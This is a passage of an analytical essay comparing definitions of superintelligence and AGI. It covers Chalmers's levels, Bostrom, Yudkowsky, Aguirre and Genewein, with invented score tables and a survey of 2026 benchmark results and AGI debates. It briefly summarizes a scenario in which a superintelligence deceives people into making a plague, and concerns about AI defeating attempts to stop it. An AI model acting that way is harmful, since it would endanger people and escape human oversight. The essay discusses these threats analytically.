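After ten doublings the machines would be 1,024 times faster, and only about a day and a half of the four years would remain. If the doublings continued on this schedule, the machines' speed would become infinite at the end of the fourth year. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics rule this out, but he thinks machines might still far exceed human speed in a fairly short time.

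This second argument starts with a machine that matches humans, so the parity definition fits it, provided that the reference human is a good chip designer. A typical adult cannot design a chip, so a machine that merely matched that adult at chip design could not either.

### Chalmers's three levels

Chalmers divides the route to superintelligence into three levels.

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
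- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each level corresponds to a premise of Chalmers's argument. The first premise is that there will be AI within centuries. The second and third are that AI+ will follow within decades and AI++ within decades after that. All three make an exception for "defeaters", events that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to prevent the research. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat more than half.

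A machine that matched a typical adult at every task would be AI on this scale, two levels below superintelligence (AI++). A machine that matched the best adult at each task would arguably be AI+, because no single person has all those skills, but it would still be far below AI++.

The threshold for AI++ in the mouse comparison depends on how the gap in intelligence is measured. Suppose a mouse scores 1 on an intelligence test and the most intelligent human scores 100. If "as far beyond" refers to the difference between the scores, AI++ begins at 100 + 99 = 199. If it refers to the ratio, AI++ begins at 100 × 100 = 10,000. Chalmers does not need to choose between these readings, because his argument only requires AI++ to be far above AI+.

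He assumes that a single measure of intelligence exists and can rank any two systems. He admits that people might question this assumption, and says he will later consider how to do without it. A single measure allows a strength to make up for a weakness, so a system could reach AI++ overall while remaining worse than an adult at some task. He also treats intelligence and speed as separate, so running an AI system a thousand times faster would not move it up a level.

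Chalmers also stipulates that, for the purposes of his argument, intelligence depends only on what a system does and would do, which makes his levels easier to apply. Some philosophers hold that a machine could copy all human behavior without understanding anything. Chalmers disagrees, but he doesn't have to settle the matter, because a system that produced apparently superintelligent work would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

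### Bostrom's definitions of 1998 and 2014

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". These fields include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a machine that excelled only at mathematics and programming would not qualify. The definition leaves open whether the intellect is a computer, a network of computers or living brain tissue, and whether it is conscious.

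Bostrom says that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The parity definition would exclude them for doing worse at such tasks, even if they counted as intellects, because conversation is a cognitive task that almost any adult can perform. An employee can hold a conversation on a company's behalf, but the company would still not meet Bostrom's requirement of being an intellect, because the intellect doing the talking is the employee.

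Bostrom wrote the paper to forecast when superhuman AI would arrive, and he argued that it would be within the first third of the twenty-first century. He first estimated how much computing power would equal a human brain. He multiplied the number of neurons by the number of connections each has, the rate of signals and the information in each signal, and got about 10¹⁷ operations per second. An estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, based on the retina, was only 10¹⁴. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹². Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure, about six doublings away, between 2004 and 2008, depending on whether speed doubled every 12 or 18 months. For the higher figure, his dates were 2015 and 2024.

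All of these dates are for hardware that equals one brain. Bostrom then asked how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI. That question makes sense only if the two are different, so for his forecast he needed a definition of superintelligence well above human level.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a slightly different definition, which Sotos's essay *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* quotes: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition replaces "the best human brains" with "humans". Read literally, that is a lower bar, since a chess master greatly exceeds typical humans at chess without being the best in the world. According to Sotos, Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above beetles. With a gap that large, the change in wording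 probably makes little practical difference.

Both halves of the definition suit the book's subject, which is risk. In one of its scenarios, as Sotos summarizes it, a superintelligence wants to destroy humanity with a plague. It designs the microbe, then recruits people to obtain the supplies and make it, or deceives them into doing so. To succeed, the machine has to be much better than its opponents at biology, planning and persuasion, because a machine that only matched them would often lose. But it need not be better at everything. "Virtually all" allows for weaknesses that would make it no less dangerous, such as having no ear for music.

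Sotos disputes how much a great lead in intellect would achieve. A brilliant plan may require seven billion doses of vaccine-resistant smallpox, which would take time to make however clever the planner is, and people could use that time to interfere. If he is right, a system could meet Bostrom's definition and people could still stop it, at least at first.

### Outperforming an entire field of experts

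Good and Bostrom compare the machine with individuals, while *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, compares it with humanity's combined expertise. According to its table of AI types, a superintelligence could outperform that expertise in generality, quality, speed or some other respect. A system could therefore qualify through speed, which Chalmers would not count as extra intelligence.

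To illustrate superintelligence, Aguirre asks readers to imagine a large number of AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed with enormous memories and excellent coordination. He calls this a bare minimum. He thinks dealing with such a system would be more like negotiating with a more advanced civilization than talking to another mind.

Aguirre opposes building AGI or superintelligence, and he chooses his levels to mark changes in what AI could do to society. Full AGI could replace individual workers. Superintelligence could replace companies, nations or civilization, so it makes sense that he measures it against groups. But his wording is inconsistent. In his introduction, he describes general-purpose systems, "particularly ones often called" AGI or superintelligence, that are as good as or better than humans across nearly all tasks. That standard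 is close to the parity definition and far below the one for superintelligence in his table.

Genewein and colleagues also use groups, but they specify tens of thousands of experts who work on one problem for ten years. Their ASI must outperform these experts and work faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. At that speed, it would have at most a year to outdo 200,000 person-years of work by a team of 20,000.

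One definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI) requires the system to beat large groups of people. A practical reason given for this high bar is that a single ASI may consist of millions of instances working in parallel, much as one language model today serves many users at once. If the bar were one human expert, the definition would have to specify whether to compare the expert with one instance or with all of them.

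This choice also makes the gap between parity and ASI partly a matter of computing power. In the earlier illustration, 10,000 copies of a human-level system, each 50 times faster than a person, did up to 500,000 person-years of work per year, more than enough labor to replace the 20,000 experts. If each copy matched the best specialist in every field and the work divided well among them, the copies might together meet the definition of ASI, although each would only match a human. No number of copies that only matched a typical adult would meet it, because much of the work would be too hard for any of them.

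Genewein and colleagues want to study how AI might progress beyond AGI, through larger systems, new methods, groups of cooperating AI systems, or systems that improve themselves, so they need AGI and ASI to be clearly far apart but don't need an exact boundary for either. They also describe an upper limit, "universal AI", which would achieve the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, a measure of average performance over all computable tasks. No computer can run universal AI, so real systems can only approach it. ASI lies somewhere between this limit and the median human.

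### The 2025 call for a ban

The *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for going ahead. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, released the statement on October 22, 2025, according to a signatory's article in Asia Times.

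The sentence that people signed does not define superintelligence, but a paragraph of context above the signatures describes it as something that leading AI companies intend to build within a decade and that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" most naturally means each person taken separately, as with Good's machine, but it could also mean humanity working together, which is closer to Aguirre's table.

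A high bar helps a petition because it limits the demand to systems that do not yet exist, so people who disagree about today's chatbots can still sign. The signatories included former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Future of Life Institute (2025) put the total at more than 15,000 within days of the release. The context paragraph also includes praise for "innovative" AI tools, which the signatories evidently don't want to ban.

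The prohibition would apply to development, so it would have to take effect before any system fit the description. The description therefore works more as an account of what companies are aiming for than as a test for a finished product. A regulator would have to decide which projects were likely to lead to such a system, and the description doesn't help with that.

Yudkowsky also wants to prevent the development of superintelligence. His Arbital entry defines it as strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain, which is among the strictest definitions. It follows, importantly for his warnings, that if a person can spot a systematic error in a system's estimates, or think of a better plan than the one it is following, the system is probably not superintelligent. A superintelligence might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, but nobody could predict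 that its estimate would be 10% too low.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, defines superintelligence slightly more loosely, as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of problem that involves predicting events or steering them toward a goal. The definition excludes problems that leave no room to do much better than people, which serves the same purpose as "optimal" in the earlier definition. Prediction and steering would also let a machine defeat attempts to stop it, which is the book's main concern.

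### Companies' uses of the word

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, writes in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) that people often see AGI as the point where AI can match human performance at all tasks, and that superintelligence goes far beyond it. A system that only just met the parity definition of superintelligence would therefore be AGI in his vocabulary. Just over four months earlier, Microsoft had used "superintelligence" in the title of its announcement about medical diagnosis, where the word referred to a single profession.

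The adjectives in "humanist superintelligence" and "personal superintelligence" do not specify how capable the system will be. Suleyman uses "humanist" to answer the question of what kind of AI the world really wants, and Meta uses "personal" to tell customers whom the product is for.

OpenAI's public statements say more about performance but don't define superintelligence. *AI progress and recommendations* claims that OpenAI's systems can outperform the smartest humans in some very difficult intellectual competitions. It also calls AI systems "spikey" (jagged) and says that they have serious weaknesses. OpenAI thinks they are closer to 80% of the way to an AI researcher than to 20%. This is hard to check, because the last fifth of a researcher's abilities may be harder to reproduce than the first four fifths.

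The company's 2018 definition of AGI, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote, requires a system to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". A system that only matched people would not meet it. One that outperformed them at most paid work could meet it but fail the parity definition if it were bad at the remaining jobs or at unpaid tasks, such as settling a family quarrel. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that commercial incentives can make a goal like this popular even when it has little scientific or social merit.

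Companies have little reason to define superintelligence exactly. They can use a vague term to describe both a long-term aim to investors and a new product to customers, and critics could use a precise definition to show that a company had missed its target. This is a guess about their motives, but it fits the fact that the adjectives companies attach to "superintelligence" are often clearer than the word itself.

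### A standard with no human in it

Zenil's test requires flawless abstraction (finding the key features of data) and flawless prediction. It does not use human performance as a standard, so matching the best person would not help a machine pass.

An absolute standard avoids disputes about typical adults and experts, and it doesn't change when people get better tools. It also avoids the question of how far a system must surpass people, because it doesn't compare the system with them. But "flawless" allows no exceptions, so a system that found the right pattern 999,999 times in a million would fail, even though it might be far more capable than Good's machine. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar ideal, universal AI, which they treat as a limit that real systems can approach but that they don't expect any system to reach.

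Zenil designed his standard as a test, so it makes sense that it emphasizes two measurable abilities. It is less clear whether these abilities cover everything people mean by intelligence. Comforting a friend, for example, involves prediction, but a machine might predict the friend's reactions perfectly and have no interest in comforting anyone.

### The definitions side by side

The table separates who sets the bar, how many tasks count and how large a lead the system needs.

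| Definition | Reference human | Breadth | Required margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity definition | An adult human | Every cognitive task | None |
| Good | The cleverest person | All intellectual activities | "Far" above |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly" above |
| Chalmers (AI++) | The most intelligent human | A single overall measure | At least the gap between that person and a mouse |
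| Yudkowsky | All humans | Every cognitive domain | "Significant", unless nothing could do better |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Any human | Almost all prediction and steering problems with room for improvement | "Much" more capable |
| *Keep the Future Human* (table) | Collective human expertise | All domains | "Far" above |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "Significantly" above |
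| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts working for ten years | Virtually all tasks and domains | Reliably better, and perhaps ten times faster |
| Suleyman | Humans | All tasks | "Far beyond" |
| Zenil | None | Abstraction and prediction | No errors |

Most of the superiority definitions describe the margin over humans with an adverb. Genewein and colleagues give a number for speed, and Chalmers compares the margin to the gap between humans and mice, but nobody specifies how many points or percent would count as a "significant" lead. The parity definition needs no such figure. Its main uncertainty is the meaning of "an adult human" in the second column.

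Definitions also differ in breadth, even when their wording is similar. A system that falls short at a single task could still meet a definition that says "essentially all", "virtually all" or "practically every", but not one that says "all".

### Parity and Bostrom's definition are independent

Bostrom's 2014 definition sounds stricter than parity, but a system can meet either one and fail the other. Take 20 domains, and let m(d) be the machine's margin over the human in domain d. The parity definition requires

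m(d) ≥ 0 in all 20 domains.

Bostrom's definition requires a large lead in virtually all of them. He gives no numbers, so suppose that a large lead is 30 points and that "virtually all" means at least 17 domains:

m(d) ≥ 30 in at least 17 of the 20 domains.

The four machines below have invented scores, and the human scores 50 in every domain.

| Machine | Scores | Average | Parity definition | Bostrom's definition |
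|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 90 in 17 domains, 40 in 3 | 82.5 | Fails | Passes |
| X | 50 in all 20 | 50 | Passes | Fails |
| Y | 90 in 17 domains, 50 in 3 | 84 | Passes | Passes |
| Z | 90 in 2 domains, 40 in 18 | 45 | Fails | Fails |

W does not meet the parity definition because it falls short of an adult human in three domains, even though it far exceeds humans in the others. X does not meet Bostrom's definition because it doesn't exceed humans in any domain.

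The comparison doesn't depend on the exact numbers 17 and 30. If "virtually all" meant 19 domains out of 20, a machine with 19 large leads and one shortfall would replace W in the example. X would fail if the definition required any lead at all.

Sotos draws systems of this kind as radar diagrams in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*. Each of 20 domains is a direction from the center, a gray circle marks human performance, and a heavy black line marks the machine's. The line for his superintelligence extends beyond the circle in all but three domains. It is unclear from the caption whether the line falls inside the circle in those three, which would make the machine like W, or only touches it, which would make the machine like Y and satisfy both definitions.

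Sotos's pairing of a human with savant software is close to superintelligence as defined here, if one leaves aside the objection to counting people as part of the system. The pair matches an adult human at every cognitive task, but it outperforms humans at far too few tasks to meet Bostrom's definition.

The superiority and parity definitions are independent only because "virtually" allows exceptions. Without exceptions, any system that met the superiority definition would also meet the parity one, since a system far ahead of humans in every domain at least matches them in every domain. Good's definition implies parity because it uses the word "all", and Yudkowsky's does because a machine that performs as well as anything could is never worse than a human. Both are strictly more demanding than parity, whereas Bostrom's requires a higher level of performance in fewer domains.

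An average lead over people in every domain can hide failures at particular tasks, as KataGo's losses to a weak Go opponent show. Good's definition therefore guarantees parity only if it requires the machine to surpass people at each activity, not just in each subject.

The difference would matter in practice if a ban used one of these definitions. A ban that used the parity definition would not cover W until its developers had fixed all three weaknesses, even though W far surpassed people at almost everything else. A ban that used Bostrom's definition would not cover X or any number of copies of it, unless the rule treated the copies as a single system.

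## Should one weak skill disqualify a system, and do today's systems have one?

The parity definition disqualifies a system for one weak skill. Critics find this too strict, and many definitions of AGI are less strict. The choice of definition affects how people classify current AI systems, which can solve research problems in mathematics but still fail at much ordinary office work.

### Three rules for a verdict

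An evaluator needs a rule for turning a system's performance profile into a verdict, and three are common. As before, m(t) is the machine's score minus the human's.

- Every task: m(t) is zero or more for every task. The parity definition uses this rule.
- Most tasks: m(t) is zero or more for at least a set share of the tasks, such as nine in ten.
- Average: the mean of m(t) across all the tasks is zero or more.

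The invented scores below, out of 100, compare a machine with an adult who has worked in the same office for three months.

| Task | Adult | Machine | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a letter | 50 | 95 | +45 |
| Finding an error in a program | 55 | 90 | +35 |
| Answering questions about tax | 60 | 90 | +30 |
| Building a spreadsheet | 70 | 92 | +22 |
| Checking invoices | 80 | 98 | +18 |
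| Writing a report | 65 | 80 | +15 |
| Reading a floor plan | 75 | 78 | +3 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 80 | 82 | +2 |
| Working out what a client wants | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| Applying corrections that colleagues made last month | 85 | 15 | −70 |

The machine fails the every-task rule because it forgets what its colleagues have told it. It passes the most-tasks rule by succeeding at nine out of ten tasks, and the average rule with a mean margin of +10.

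The most-tasks and average rules can also give different results. A machine that led an adult by 60 points on four tasks and trailed by 10 on six would be 18 points ahead on average, but it would match the adult on fewer than half of the tasks.

Under the most-tasks rule, the verdict depends on how the evaluator divides up the work. Suppose the evaluator split the last row into five tasks, such as remembering a client's preferences and using a new filing system, and the machine failed all five. It would match the adult on nine of 14 tasks, or 64%, and would no longer pass. The every-task rule gives the same verdict before and after the split, although an evaluator could still hide the weakness by merging the last row into a broad task such as "office work".

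The average depends on how much credit the machine gets for outscoring the adult. If the evaluator caps the machine's scores at the adult's level, its mean margin drops from +10 to −7. With the cap, the mean can reach zero only if the machine at least matches the adult on every task, so the average rule becomes the every-task rule.

Single scores already rank commercial systems. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But Carbon still led on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. A company that wanted to automate its workflows would learn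 more from AutomationBench than from the index.

### The case against requiring every task

Falling for an optical illusion does not show that a person lacks general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that an AI system's errors on easy tasks likewise do not, on their own, rule out even outstanding general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. Because AI systems differ from people in their construction, origins and needs, Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect them to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make.

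One of their examples is software that labels pictures. Researchers can make it mislabel a picture by changing the picture too slightly for people to notice. Critics have concluded that such programs never learned what the objects were. But experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs respond consistently to features of the pictures that people cannot see. On this account, the software makes different mistakes from ours because it uses a different method.

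The argument also limits what we can infer from a success. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this establishes human-level intelligence. In people, the ability to solve such puzzles may go along with other abilities, but nobody has shown that the same is true of machines.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would not accept an average score in place of the every-task requirement. An evaluator could list tasks, weight them and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but another evaluator could choose equally plausible weights and get a very different number. Requiring a system to match humans at most tasks has a similar weakness, because there is no definitive way to divide thinking into tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel recommend giving up the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence altogether.

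This is persuasive as an account of intelligence in general, but the parity definition only compares a system with adult humans at tasks that adults can do. The argument raises a different problem for the definition, because Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages for as long as human minds and AI systems have different architectures. If so, AI systems may never meet the parity definition, even if they transform science and the economy.

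Goldfeder and colleagues go further and deny that human cognition is general. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, because programmers can easily build software that plays far better. In their view, people think of themselves as general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. They say a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, since the first is about a brain with unlimited resources, which no real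 person has.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would qualify if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. The researchers would measure how quickly it learns new skills, and would not require it to master every human task at once. They think trying to do so would be wasteful, because a system that spreads limited resources over many tasks will usually do worse at each than a specialist, and training on one task can make a system worse at another. They would therefore use separate AI systems for tasks as different as protein folding and laundry.

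Measuring speed of learning is practical because an evaluator can test it on a few new tasks without listing every existing skill. But it does not settle whether one weak skill should disqualify a system. If a system learns accounting in an hour and negotiation in 20 years, an evaluator still needs a rule for combining the two results. The phrase "any task" also implies a stricter version of the every-task rule, since a single human skill that the system could never learn to exceed would disqualify it. Goldfeder and colleagues count tasks beyond human ability only if they have "utility", which they do not define.

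### Why one missing skill can matter

A missing skill can keep a system dependent on people, however high its average score. Someone using the machine in the table has to repeat last month's corrections whenever they apply, or check its work for the same mistakes, and its lead at translation doesn't reduce that effort.

The effect on speed is easy to calculate. Let s be the share of a job, measured in hours of human work, that the system cannot do. Even if the system did everything else instantly, the job would go faster by a factor of only

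1 ÷ s.

If people still have to do 5% of the work, the job can go at most 20 times faster, however good the system is at the other 95%. Genewein and colleagues expect the cognitive tasks that still need people to become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, which evaluates AI systems, recently estimated the speed-up of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three. In the formula, a factor of 1.9 means that people still do about 53% of the work. This is only a rough guide to the size of such bottlenecks, because research also has to wait for experiments and computing power.

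However, the reply does not justify disqualifying a system for every weakness. A system that could do everything except write limericks would depend on people very little. An evaluator could try to count only indispensable skills, but which skills are indispensable depends on the work. A publisher of comic verse, for example, would need limericks. The every-task rule avoids arguments about which skills matter, but it gives writing limericks the same weight as the ability to learn.

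### What current systems do well and badly

The scores below all date from September 2026, except the AutomationBench score, which is from November.

| Test | What the system has to do | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, with an adapter | Work out unfamiliar games | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3, with neutral software | Work out unfamiliar games | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
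| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Do realistic office tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Develop software, among other technical work | GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Carry out business workflows with many steps | Gemini 4 Carbon | 53.9% |

The mathematics and software scores come from ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. Most adults could not solve a single FrontierMath problem at this level, so the test is a poor way to compare a system with a typical adult. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

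Systems with such abilities have done badly at simple-looking games. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was therefore puzzled by the model's low scores on ARC-AGI-3. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that the model scored 7.78% on the test's semi-private games in July 2026. The best score in March had been 0.51%.

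Each ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and offers a few actions, and the player has to work out the rest. The organizers set the difficulty by testing human players, and people can solve all the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This does not mean every person can solve every game.

The score also penalizes taking more actions than first-time human players, so systems can get 62.7% in very different ways. A system that finished every level but took about 26% more actions than people would score roughly that. If all levels counted equally, so would a system that matched people on 63% of the levels and failed the rest, but only this second system would be unable to do something that people can do.

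With the adapter, which preserves Astra's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, the model took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. On average it took 51.7% fewer per level, Live Science reports. With the neutral software, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, its score fell from 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting to 38.6% at medium. With the adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at every setting from medium upward. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five of the model's metrics after the launch, so small differences between the figures mean little. The large gap between the two setups suggests that Astra struggled more to keep track of its earlier reasoning than to work out the games.

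Other researchers have improved scores without changing the model. Zeng and colleagues built software that has a model write each game's rules as a computer program, test them against what happens in the game, and use the program to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this software, up from 13.33%. The researchers reported this result without verification by ARC Prize. They also gave the model a second attempt at its worst games and kept the better score. Still, if outside software can remove a model's weakness, that weakness is poor evidence that a complete AI system, including such software, falls short of an adult.

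Astra's results on office work are less impressive. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%. On AutomationBench, Astra scored only 41.4%. Neither Business Standard nor the Hindustan Times gives human scores for the office tests, so the results do not show whether Astra does better or worse than people.

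Some weaknesses are harder to score. Anthropic gave teams of specialists 16 hours to work with Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, on problems involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Most participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days. But Anthropic's assessment, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For example, the model cited barely relevant research and overestimated the novelty of small changes to existing work. No team's report has scored above three out of ten for feasibility.

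OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, from late November 2026, drew a similar complaint. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz credits it with "very high intelligence" but "very low wisdom", because it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. This is one blogger's judgment, though he says most of the feedback he has seen supports it. If he is right, the model is worse than most adults at an everyday task, since people can usually tell what a colleague is asking for.

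Lists of weaknesses go out of date quickly. Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot. Robot control is only partly cognitive, but the jump shows how much one update can change a model's strengths and weaknesses. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, and that weakness also needs to be rechecked in newer systems.

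Reliability complicates all of these comparisons, because a system may succeed at a task once and fail on the next attempt. METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. For each AI system, it estimates the length of task that the system completes half the time, and the shorter length that it completes 80% of the time. Suppose that a system's chance of completing a task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + t ÷ 8),

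where t is the number of hours the task takes a person. METR fits curves of this general shape to its results, but the 8 is invented.

| Chance of success | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 99% | About 5 minutes |

This system "can do a day's work" in the sense that it succeeds at half of eight-hour tasks. An employer who needs an 80% success rate could give it only two-hour tasks. The parity definition doesn't require a 100% success rate, because people fail at long tasks too. The system would be far behind skilled people if they completed 90% of the eight-hour tasks, but ahead if they completed 40%.

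### Does human-level AI already exist?

In early 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego, who argued that current language models already have general intelligence. In the university's account of their argument, Johnson says the four look for breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth within each.

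Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The first covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second covers gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third covers revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think the best language models meet the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would exclude almost all people.

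They use a version of the most-tasks rule that compares a machine with an individual human. They argue that a machine need not do every cognitive task, because no person can. They also argue that inventing facts does not disqualify a machine, since people have false memories and biases, and that a machine does not need a body that moves, since the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Chen also complains that the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence, so his conclusion does not imply that any current system meets the parity definition.

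Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that good test results are not enough. A model trained on questions that resemble a test may do well on that test but fail in slightly different conditions. They say that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in new situations, and that current models still need people to set their tasks, judge the results and correct mistakes.

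In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people, so a test that scored only verdicts would not have shown how they differed. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models remained confident.

These critics emphasize systematic failures, which puts them closer to the every-task rule than to the most-tasks rule. But they also object that the same behavior can come from different mental processes. Pigeons can learn to sort photographs by whether they show people, including photographs they haven't seen before, without being able to reason about people. None of the three rules takes account of how a system produces its answers, so better scores alone would not fully satisfy these critics.

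Some of their evidence is now out of date. They discounted early proofs by language models as the product of fast searches through known techniques. Since then, as Genewein and colleagues note, AI systems have produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. These results make AI's mathematical ability harder to dismiss, but they do not show that the same systems are reliable outside mathematics.

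*Turing cycles* (2026) raises a more basic objection to the *Nature* comment by Chen and colleagues. It criticizes them for moving from "general intelligence" to the term "artificial general intelligence", and argues that their question is a bigger problem than their answer.

The dispute resumed in September 2026 with the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and added, "I think it might be about this model." He also left it to users to decide whether Astra counted as AGI, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. OpenAI did not formally call Astra AGI in its launch materials. If Brockman meant the company's own definition, which refers to "most economically valuable work", he was using a most-tasks rule.

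ARC Prize uses the every-task rule. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under this definition, one human skill that Astra could not learn as efficiently as a human would disqualify it, despite its success at ARC-AGI-3.

Gary Marcus, one of the three critics of the *Nature* comment, called Astra impressive but asked how robust its new abilities were. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) expected it to have problems with open-ended real-world tasks and to do better where a computer can check the answer. He also pointed to ten tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet in 2024. Diario TI reports that a few days later he estimated Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria. Astra would then fail on this list under either the every-task or the most-tasks rule. But Chen and colleagues could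 reply that the tasks Marcus and Brundage chose leave out much of what Astra does well.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who writes a newsletter about AI, takes a position between the two sides. He defines AGI as AI that equals most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. This sets a high bar but doesn't require success at every task, and it excludes work that involves dealing with other people. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He says these gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors or invented facts.

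There is a strong case that current systems already match a typical adult at most tasks. The case that they match an expert at most tasks is weaker, as Mollick's verdict suggests. If a system must match people at every task, today's systems probably fail, given the reports of poor judgment and misunderstood requests. Those reports don't contradict the conclusion of Chen and colleagues, who never claimed that a generally intelligent system has to match people at everything.

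## What does the word mean in laws and government documents?

A legal definition of superintelligence can determine which projects must stop and who might go to prison. Three recent American texts define the term or a close variant: two bills before Congress and an executive order that President Donald Trump signed in September 2026. The bills compare AI with human beings, as the parity definition does, but the order does not, so its definition of "Super Intelligence" includes a program that predicts ice cream sales.

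### Three conditions in a 2025 bill

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. The bill would create a program in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of the following characteristics.

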